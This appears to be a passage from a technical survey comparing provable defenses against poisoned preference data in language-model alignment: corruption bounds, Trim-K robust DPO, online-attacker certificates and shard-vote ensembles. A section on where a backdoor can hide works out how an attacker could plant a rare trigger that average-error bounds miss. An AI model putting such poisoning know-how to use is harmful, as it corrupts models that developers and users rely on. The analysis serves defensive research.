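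At 1% corruption, this formula gives no usable figure. The theorem requires $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon = 0.05$, but $\xi$ can't exceed $4/d$ when feature vectors have length at most 1, so the model can have at most 80 features. For a failure probability of 5%, the exponential is about 100, which cancels the factor $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The formula also has an unstated constant factor.

The theorem is more useful for describing how the shortfall shrinks as corruption falls. Reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% lowers the bound about 47-fold. Mandal and colleagues also prove bounds under weaker coverage assumptions. These shrink like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the same reduction lowers them only 10-fold or about 3-fold. All their proofs assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They ran simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

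### Limiting how far the policy moves

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* bounds the distance between the attacked policy and the one that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean data. The attacker can flip up to $K$ labels but can't insert comparisons or rewrite text. The theorem covers only log-linear policies, for which flipping a label shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector is the comparison's impact, $s_i$, which a developer can compute without knowing whether the label was flipped.

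Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest impact. After Trim-K removes the top $K$ comparisons, the highest impact left is $s_{(K+1)}$, and the gradient differs from the clean gradient by at most

$$B = \frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first term accounts for the honest comparisons that trimming discards, and the second accounts for the flips that survive trimming. The weights of the two policies differ by at most $B/\mu$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the training loss. Curvature pulls the two training runs back together at each step, and without it the gap could keep growing throughout training. On every prompt, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $\tfrac12 (B/\mu)^2$.

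The main experiment uses 160,000 Reddit comparisons and 384 features. With 1% of the comparisons flipped and $\beta = 1$, $B$ is at most 0.06. The proof assumes that both runs stay within some distance $R$ of the starting weights, which already keeps them from ending more than $2R$ apart. The value of $\mu$ comes from the flattest part of that region and falls as the number of features grows. From the definitions, $B/\mu$ can be smaller than $2R$ at 1% flips only if the policy has at most 14 features. A variant adds a penalty for leaving the starting weights. With 384 features, its bound can approach $R$ but not go below it, so it can't rule out an attack that undoes all the training.

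The method can still work in practice. With 30% of the labels flipped by a targeted attack, the divergence from the clean policy was 0.289 for ordinary DPO and 0.118 for Trim-K with the penalty. It was 0.130 with the penalty alone, so trimming contributed little. In smaller tests with 5% flipped, the defense did more harm than the attack. On the Reddit data, the divergence was 0.015 without a defense and 0.030 with the penalty, with or without trimming. None of the tests used a 1% attack.

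The same experiments show that a method with a guarantee against one kind of corruption can do harm under another. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the DPO loss for a known rate of random flips and prove that the shortfall shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/4}$. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) describes their corruption model as strictly weaker. The correction lowered the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 with 30% random flips, but raised it from 0.289 to 1.079 when the attacker chose the same number of flips.

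### An attacker who watches the training

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a model that learns from one item at a time. Each item has probability $\varepsilon$ of coming from an attacker, who sees the model's current weights before choosing it. They bound the model's long-run average loss $\rho$ on test items drawn from a distribution fixed in advance.

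Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $\theta'$ the weights after one update and $\ell(\theta)$ the loss. For any function $g$ of the weights,

$$\rho \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\, z}\; \Big\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[g(\theta')] - g(\theta) \Big\},$$

where $z$ is the attacker's item. To see why, call the right-hand side $C$. At every step, the loss plus the expected change in $g$ is at most $C$. Over a long run the changes in $g$ cancel except for the first and last values, so the average loss is at most $C$ too.

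The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, but finding a good $g$ and computing the bound are practical only for simple algorithms. Bose and colleagues do this for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \theta^\top z)$, where $z$ is the feature vector multiplied by the label, 1 or −1. They restrict $g$ to quadratic functions and find the best one by convex optimization. A misclassified item has a loss of at least 1, so the certificate also limits the average error rate.

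They computed certificates for 1–5% poisoning on image tasks, and the losses under their simulated attacks stayed below the certified bounds. They also tested a linear reward model on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate single responses for qualities such as helpfulness. They took the model's input features from a pretrained BERT model and reduced them to 30 dimensions. For both the image tasks and HelpSteer, they used the certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

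The theorem would also cover a linear reward model trained on comparisons rather than on ratings like HelpSteer's, with $z$ as the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. For 160,000 comparisons and 30 features, the optimization has about 20 million variables, so a developer might have to estimate the bound from a sample.

### The guarantees side by side

| Method | What it bounds | Attacker | Models | With 1,600 of 160,000 flipped |
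|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 shards | Whether one output can change | Changes up to nine comparisons in any way | Any | No certificate |
| Vote over 3,201 shards | Whether one output can change | Changes up to 1,600 comparisons in any way | Any that can learn from 50 comparisons | Certifies unanimous votes only |
| Mandal and colleagues | Average reward lost | Changes a share $\varepsilon$ in any way | Linear rewards and transitions | No usable figure |
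| Trim-K | Change in the policy on every prompt | Flips up to $K$ labels | Log-linear policies | Too loose with more than 14 features |
| Bose and colleagues | Long-run average loss on chosen test items | Supplies each item with probability $\varepsilon$ after seeing the weights | Linear classifiers and reward models | A computable figure, which may be loose |

The shard counts assume that a flip stays in its shard, which requires leaving the label out of the hash.

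### Where a backdoor can hide

A bound on average error can fail to rule out a rare backdoor. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand, getting all of those prompts wrong adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average error, so only a bound below 0.1% rules out complete failure on them. If the trigger never appears in the distribution used for the average, no bound on that average can rule out the backdoor.

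The attacker in Bose and colleagues' setting could plant such a trigger. Suppose a feature appears only in the attacker's items. Those items push the feature's weight up while the penalty on large weights shrinks it at each step, so it settles near $\varepsilon/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. At 1% poisoning with $\lambda = 0.01$, which is within the range they tried, the weight reaches about 1. That is enough to decide a comparison between two otherwise similar responses, yet the loss on test items without the trigger needn't change.

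Mandal and colleagues' uniform coverage assumption excludes triggers this rare. If a feature differs between the paired responses in only a share $p$ of the clean comparisons, then $\xi$ is at most $4p$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the condition $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon$ requires $p$ to be at least 1.25%. At that rate, a dataset with 1,600 poisoned comparisons needs at least 2,000 honest ones that involve the feature. This helps explain why trimming can fail, despite having a proof, against attacks like those of Wu and colleagues, where probably too few honest comparisons contradicted the poisoned ones.

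A vote certificate applies to a triggered prompt as much as to any other, but it covers few changes. If the attacker puts about 80 of the 1,600 flips in each of 20 shards, all 20 models may learn the backdoor and vote for the harmful response, and the system would report the highest possible radius, nine. The certificate is still valid, because changing nine more comparisons wouldn't alter the result. But it doesn't show what the 1,600 flips have already done, and the developer doesn't know how many flips the attacker made.

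### Choosing a method

If the reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, splitting the data is probably not worth it. For a layer trained with a quadratic penalty, the earlier limit on flips, $\lambda N \Delta / U$, also applies to the choice between two responses, where $\Delta$ is the change in weights that would reverse that choice. With the same values as before ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $U = 1$), one layer trained on all 160,000 comparisons withstands 159 flips.

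Splitting the same data into 20 shards gives a weaker guarantee. Each layer trains on 8,000 comparisons, and reversing its preference takes at least eight flips if $\Delta$ is the same. An attacker has to reverse ten layers to tie a unanimous vote, which takes at least 80 flips, so the ensemble withstands 79. Counting votes alone certifies only nine flips. The single layer does better because an attacker must outweigh all the data instead of only half the shards. It also avoids the loss of accuracy from splitting.

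This calculation, the two linear-model theorems and the computable version of Bose and colleagues' bound don't apply when training changes every layer of the model. Splitting is then the only one of these methods with a usable proof. It makes most sense when the developer expects only a few bad comparisons, or when most of the poison comes from a few sources. If each annotator's comparisons stay in one shard and a single annotator made all 1,600 flips, those flips can't change the result of any vote of 12–8 or wider.

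Training on all the data is a better choice when the main concern is average quality and the errors are scattered. In the experiment with 30% random flips, for example, the correction for random flips reduced the damage from careless labeling by about three quarters. A developer who chooses this correction should have good reason to believe that nobody selected the flips on purpose.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by training the policy on all the comparisons, which preserves the policy's accuracy, and using a partitioned ensemble of reward models only as a gate that every response must pass. The gate's certificate for a rejected text applies to the text itself, so it holds even if the policy that generated the text is poisoned.
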